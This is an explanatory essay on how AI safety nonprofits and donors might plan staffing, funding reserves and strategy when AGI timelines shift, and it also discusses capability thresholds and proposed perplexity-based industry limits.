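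Some people have arranged their lives around a near date. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He told Matteo Wong, for the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), that he did not save for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. Alice Blair told Forbes in 2025 that she had left MIT because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for an AI safety organisation.

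People lose more from such choices the longer the world survives. Someone who puts off saving $10,000 a year from the age of 30 to 35 will have about $240,000 less at 65, if the money would have grown by 5% a year after inflation. A student on leave can usually go back, but the friends she started with will have graduated.

These commitments are hard to undo, so Festinger's theory implies that the people who made them should cling to their beliefs after a slip. Household finance implies that some of them will look for better-paid jobs to catch up. The same person could do both, and go on fearing AI while working on something else.

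There is no systematic evidence on burnout either. But the mood before the slip was not always healthy. "We've run out of time," Soares told Wong in an August 2025 article that described prominent worriers as close to fatalism. By December, Ladish was thanking God for more time. The two men hold different views, so their remarks cannot show that the mood changed across the field. A later date could plausibly relieve people who had begun to despair. It could also exhaust people who had been working as if only two years remained and now had to keep going for ten, much as Jensen's followers wore themselves out.

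### The leaders who stayed

The best-known evidence of commitment is Lovely's 2025 interviews with 20 people. He writes in his newsletter, Obsolete, that most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. They were still deeply committed to their cause and did not feel chastened. Their main frustration was with policy, which Kokotajlo thought was getting worse.

This is good evidence about those 20 people. They include Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him. They have secure reputations and have taken well-known public positions. Nobody interviewed the people who had left, and the slip was small and only a few months old. Jensen kept his enthusiasm through twenty failed dates while his followers quietly lost theirs, so the commitment of a field's leaders is a poor guide to everyone else's. We would expect leaders to stay committed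 whether or not junior staff were leaving.

The gap between leaders and junior staff might be wider in AI safety than it was in AI after 1987, or it might open faster. Professors kept AI going in the 1990s because they had permanent university posts. Few people in AI safety have one. Many experienced researchers work for nonprofits funded by grants of one to three years, so cuts could affect them almost as soon as they affected newcomers.

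### The pull of company salaries

People also leave for money, which could easily be mistaken for disillusionment. AI companies pay far more than most nonprofits and universities, and many add shares that have risen enormously in value. A researcher who earns $150,000 at a nonprofit and could earn $450,000 at a company gives up $300,000 every year she stays. She may have accepted that cheerfully when she thought there were three years left, but feel differently if she now expects fifteen.

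AI skills were in high demand in the 1980s too. Senator recalls that articles in the mid-1980s were written on the assumption that good AI researchers were so scarce they could choose among sponsors. He thinks this attitude probably put off organisations that might have supported them later.

Some people who take company jobs stay in AI safety, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic. A nonprofit that loses someone to a company's safety team is worse off, but the field may not be. Some people also care less about money than this argument assumes. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

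Low turnover can hide disillusionment. If AI shares crashed when a timeline slipped, companies would hire fewer people, and a nonprofit might keep staff who had lost interest but had nowhere better to go.

Knowing where people went would help to separate these explanations. A researcher who wants more money but still fears AI has a reason to join a company's safety team, while one who no longer believes in the danger could just as easily build products or leave AI altogether. Knowing when people left would also help. Companies were paying well in both 2025 and 2026, but AI forecasts moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. If people left mainly for money, the rate of departures should have stayed about the same, but if they left because the date had slipped, it should have risen late in 2025 and fallen in 2026. Safety organisations could check this by reviewing staff records and asking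 former employees why they left, but none appears to have published such results.

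## How should AI safety organisations plan for an uncertain date?

AI safety organisations have to decide whom to hire and how fast to spend without knowing whether AI timelines will slip again, or how many of their staff would stay if they did. People in the field disagree about how to plan, largely because some are most afraid of being unprepared if AGI comes soon, while others are afraid of having no money, energy or trained people left if it comes late.

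### Sprint or build

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then working at Oxford, argued in 2015 that people who do not know when a danger will arrive should lean towards preparing for it to arrive early. Many other people will have had time to work on the problem if the danger arrives late, but only those working now can help if it arrives early. The first few researchers on a neglected problem also usually achieve more each than the hundredth does.

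Lifland and colleagues have short timelines, and in their November update they wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. They think that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. A doctoral programme whose first students finish in 2031 would come too late to help with either problem.

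The philosopher Toby Ord had given much of the argument for slower work in 2014. He thought that most direct work on a danger is best done shortly before it arrives, when people know what it looks like. But he made an exception for work that makes later work better, such as setting a field's direction, learning skills and recruiting. Someone who spends this year training two good researchers adds two people's work to every later year. David Krueger's point about international agreements is another reason to start slow work early, since governments may take decades to negotiate them however many people help.

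People who want to sprint can reply that researchers are useless if they finish training too late. People who want to build can reply that the later helpers in Cotton-Barratt's argument will not appear unless somebody teaches and pays them. After the AI boom of the 1980s, there was much less money to do so.

### A worked example

Suppose "early" means that AGI arrives before 2028, "middle" means from 2028 to 2037, and "late" means after 2037. The numbers below are invented, and represent how much good an organisation does if it puts all its effort into one plan.

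| Plan | AGI comes early | Middle period | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Build capacity | 2 | 8 | 10 |

If p is the chance of early arrival and the remaining probability is split equally between the other two periods, a sprint is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, on average. Capacity-building is worth 2p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 7p, on average. The two are equal when p is 7/15, about 47%, so the organisation should sprint if p is higher than that and build capacity if it is lower.

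The 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November spans that figure, so forecasters who largely agree could give an organisation opposite advice. Capacity-building scores 6.6 to the sprint's 4.8 at 35%, but 4.5 to the sprint's 7.2 at 65%.

The choice becomes much less stark if returns diminish. Suppose an organisation needs four times the effort to achieve twice as much. At the break-even point, splitting the effort equally is then worth about 8.1, compared with 5.7 for putting everything into either plan. The best share for the sprint rises smoothly, from 35% of the effort when p is 35% to 72% when p is 65%. An organisation that changes its mind about the date should shift some staff and money, but has no reason to abandon either kind of work.

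The answer also depends heavily on the payoffs, which people seldom state:

| Change to the example | New break-even chance of early arrival |
|---|---|
| A year is too short to achieve much, so an early sprint is worth only 5 | 70% |
| New recruits are useful at once, so capacity is worth 5 if AGI comes early | 58% |
| A sprint burns people out, so it is worth 1 in the middle period and −5 late | 58% |
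| Others would do most of the later work anyway, so capacity is worth 6 in the middle period and 4 late | 27% |

Two people who agree that p is 50% can therefore disagree completely about what to do. The last row shows Cotton-Barratt's argument in numbers, which changes the answer more than most arguments about timelines do. His argument is also easier to investigate, because an organisation can ask which other groups are training researchers and whether those groups have the money to continue.

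The field can cover a mixture of work without every organisation doing some of each kind. A group of eight people that tried to do it all would probably do it badly. It makes more sense for a small group to choose work that others are neglecting, and for donors, who can see more of the field, to consider the balance.

### Thresholds instead of dates

An organisation can avoid some of this guesswork by tying its commitments to what AI can do. Several AI companies have safety policies that work this way, and Anthropic published one of the first in 2023. Each company names a dangerous ability, decides how to test for it, and promises particular safeguards once a model has it. The promise stays in force if progress is slow, with no deadline to miss, and the safeguards come due sooner if progress is fast.

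A nonprofit or donor could write a similar rule. For example, a donor might set aside $5 million and release it when an agreed outside tester finds that AI can do a month of research without help. The American government similarly pays fusion companies when they reach milestones, but here the payment would depend on a rival's progress instead of the recipient's own.

Thresholds fail if nobody can tell when a model has crossed them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure. Often, a model passes nearly every task in a test, which leaves the test little use for measuring how much better the next model is. A company that judges its own models also has a reason to find that they fall just short of a threshold.

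Some safeguards also take years to build, so a company that waits for a test result may start too late. Anthropic's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress allows for this because expected progress can trigger it, as well as observed progress. In November, the company declared the threshold met based on its expectations.

This was the cautious choice, but it brought forecasting back into a system meant to reduce the need for it. If the expected speed-up does not come, Anthropic will have taken on extra obligations because of a forecast that slipped, and people inside the company may argue for a looser rule next time. If companies recorded the thresholds they have observed themselves crossing separately from those they only expect to cross, outsiders could check the expectations later.

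### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that the shared measure would be perplexity, though Pachocki also wanted to use other measurements.

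Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, average this over a long text and reverse the sign. The result is called the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

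Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. If he is using natural logarithms, as is usual, that loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They had sounded less willing to restrain it in 2023, when *Governance of superintelligence*, which they wrote with Sutskever, called stopping its creation "unintuitively risky and difficult". They would now require safeguards before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The two positions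 are compatible, since the new proposal would delay each increase without ruling any out.

That is why Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair if companies decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough, but less fair if they have to show an outsider a specific result, such as a new way to monitor models that no longer reveal their reasoning in writing. Companies would then need safety researchers' work before they could go further, and that work would be no less urgent if timelines slipped.

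Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. He also warns that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

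Data on OpenAI's models support his first objection. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Similarly, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress that people noticed in those years.

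Companies' figures are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. The one that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, provided that everyone used the same text.

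Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an absurd example of how a company might cheat. A model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, so it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice this, but might miss a subtler trick.

They are more worried about an "overhang", which builds up if researchers keep finding better training methods that the limit forbids them to use. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, AI could quickly reach the level it would have reached without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods. They still support the proposal, preferably with a reasonable third party to judge compliance, because a flawed standard can be improved and would provide some extra time. Ajeya Cotra also called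 perplexity a natural measure for such limits.

### Choosing the date

The AI Futures Project has gone further and recommended a date. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Companies make all their AI research public, so that each country can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept an arrangement in which they could destroy one another's AI computing power. In a post introducing the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments.

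If the plan worked, governments would set the date, so people would no longer have to guess it. A safety organisation could then train students and build institutions with some confidence that they would be ready in time. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that a delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems superintelligence brings.

Getting governments to agree to a deal is the obvious difficulty. Axios mentions a gridlocked Congress, tensions with China and an American administration that had only just come round to the idea of AI safety. Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably would not listen. That is a reasonable way to write a proposal, but an organisation would be foolish to budget as if the deal will happen. Larsen (2026) suggests further research in *Plan A* but acknowledges that many of the projects matter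 only if something has already slowed AI down massively.

The scenario is a recommendation, and its writers think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. But many people remember the same group for *AI 2027*, and a careless reader could conclude from the new title that the group has moved its forecast back by thirteen years.

The scenario's method is useful even to people who reject its plan. The AI Futures Project thinks that many policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed. A nonprofit could test its own strategy this way in an afternoon, by writing one story in which AGI arrives next year and another in which it has not arrived by 2040. It might find that, in the second story, its strategy depends on a research director who has already resigned or a donor who has lost interest.

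### Work that is useful whenever AI comes

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people pay too much attention to when AI becomes capable. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI was comparable to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, and not to a separate species. They still expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations can change. They want many defences against AI's risks and consider resilience the most neglected. In November they announced a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to study these questions.

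Measures that improve resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, keep their value when an AI forecast slips. A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is better prepared for an attack by an AI or a criminal, or for a faulty software update. A laboratory that detects new diseases quickly is useful whether or not anyone ever uses AI to design one.

In the worked example, a resilience programme worth 6 whenever AGI arrived would be the best single choice only if the chance of early arrival, p, were between 43% and 50%. But the sprint could turn out to be worth only 1 and capacity-building only 2, which makes resilience attractive to an organisation that has no idea how to estimate p.

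Whether resilience is worth as much in the early case depends on the danger. It should help a great deal against cyber-attacks but less against a superintelligence nobody can control. The AI Futures Project does not expect people to keep effective control if the present race continues, so its members have good reason to rank prevention higher. Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, as one part of a broad portfolio. The two groups therefore disagree in practice about how much to spend on each defence, and people who fear a sudden loss of control will give resilience a smaller share.

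### Would an AI downturn bring more time or less money?

Kokotajlo explained in a 2025 debate why progress might slow around 2030. By his rough estimate, the cost of the largest training run had grown about 300-fold in five years, from a few million dollars. Another increase of that size would mean spending $500 billion on one run in 2030, which he thought companies could not afford. If AI had not begun to transform the economy by then, he expected something like an AI winter, or at least slower progress.

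If he is right, AGI is less likely to arrive in the middle period than the worked example assumes. Moving all of that probability to the late period raises the break-even chance from 47% to 53%, which slightly favours capacity-building.

A slowdown would give safety researchers more time, but if AI shares fell with it, their donors would have less to give. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects a crash would also make people who had warned loudly about AI look foolish for a while, and make new laws harder to pass for some years. Organisations that depend most on outsiders' approval would probably suffer first, as happened in fuel cells.

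If AGI takes longer to arrive and funding falls, total spending on safety before AGI drops only if the budget shrinks by a larger factor than the wait grows. Suppose the field spends $200 million a year and AGI is five years away, for a total of $1 billion. If a downturn halves the budget and doubles the wait, the total is still $1 billion. The field may achieve more with it, because some research has to happen in sequence and ten years allow more steps than five. If the budget falls by 80% and the wait doubles, the total drops to $400 million. These totals don't include the experience that a field loses when it dismisses people and has to hire again.

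AI progress could continue even if share prices fell. Technology shares crashed in 2000, but the number of people using the internet kept growing. AI companies could likewise lose much of their market value while their models went on improving, particularly if customers were paying for them. Safety organisations would then have less money and no extra time. However, if AI companies had to cut back, experienced researchers and computing power would become cheaper, and a nonprofit with savings could hire people it could not previously afford.

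In late 2026 there is little sign of a technical slowdown. Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures over the past year or so. But donors can prepare for a crash in AI share prices most cheaply while those prices are high. Suppose a donor has $1 billion in AI shares and gives away $40 million a year. If she sells $200 million worth and keeps the money somewhere safe, she can keep giving at the same rate for five years, whatever happens to her remaining shares.

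Donors may also have a reason to keep their AI shares, a strategy philanthropists call mission hedging. The shares are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work may need money most urgently. A donor could therefore keep some shares to pay for urgent work and some safer investments to pay for a longer effort if progress is slow.

### Grants, reserves and contracts

Long grants protect organisations through a brief loss of confidence, but they also commit money to plans that may soon be out of date. A donor can reduce this problem by guaranteeing the amount for five years and reviewing the work every year. The organisation could then count on paying its staff and still move them between projects if timelines changed. A donor who might want the money back in an emergency should say so at the start and define the emergency.

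A reserve serves the same purpose for an organisation whose donors will not commit for long. Building one from ordinary income is slow. An organisation that saves 10% of its income and spends the rest needs nine years to save a year's spending. Donors who want their grantees to survive a slipped timeline should probably fund the reserve directly, instead of treating savings as a sign that a grantee does not need a grant.

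A reserve covering a year's spending would have outlasted most of the slip in AI forecasts that began in 2025, because the forecasts started moving earlier again in early 2026. It would not have lasted through the AI winter that began in the late 1980s. A reserve is also wasted if AGI arrives before the organisation spends it. To avoid this, an organisation can decide in advance what would justify spending the reserve quickly, such as a model crossing a named threshold. The same money can then keep the organisation running if AGI arrives late, or pay for a short period of intensive work if it arrives early.

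A nonprofit can partly imitate the permanent university posts that kept AI research going in the 1990s. One with 20 researchers could guarantee five of them posts for five years, which would cost $3.75 million at $150,000 per post per year. It could hire others on shorter contracts for urgent projects, as long as it told them that the work might end. The guaranteed posts should probably go to people who can train others and whose knowledge would be hard to replace, even if they don't publish the most papers this year.

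Employers can also protect staff in case they are wrong about the date. Pension contributions cost little compared with a salary, and they help people who, like Nate Soares, would not have saved for themselves. Regular holidays are worth insisting on for the same reason. A year of 70-hour weeks may be sensible if AGI really is a year away, but an organisation that asks for it should set a date for the long hours to end. Otherwise each new forecast becomes a reason to continue, and people leave before anyone decides to stop.

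### Publishing a forecast that will change

An organisation that bases its plans on timelines should publish its probabilities, since people who hear only a date tend to treat it as certain. Probabilities for several periods are more useful than a single median date. For example, a group might put 35% on AGI arriving before 2028, 30% on 2028 to 2037, and 35% on later or never. If 2028 began without AGI, readers could see that the group had thought this more likely than not, and that the other two probabilities should rise to about 46% and 54% unless the group had learned something else.

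The group can then say what it would do in each case. A funder might accept a later date calmly if the original grant application explained how the work would change. Organisations without forecasters can use a range of published forecasts rather than invent their own, and explain which of their projects depend on them.

When forecasters revise on a schedule, readers do not have to wonder why a date changed when it did. In April 2026, AI Futures Project announced that it was tentatively planning to update its forecasts every quarter, and repeated its promise to update in both directions. A forecaster who has to report every three months cannot wait for news that makes an old prediction look better. Lifland and Kokotajlo also kept their original score for *AI 2027*'s predictions and added a later, higher one beside it, so readers could see both.

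No schedule will suit every piece of news. After METR's report on Anthropic, the group published an update between two regular ones and titled it the update for quarter "3.5". The forecasters published it quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Publishing quickly was probably right for specialists, who needed the information and could check it. But an organisation deciding whether to dismiss its long-term staff or spend its whole reserve can usually wait a few weeks to see whether the new numbers hold up.
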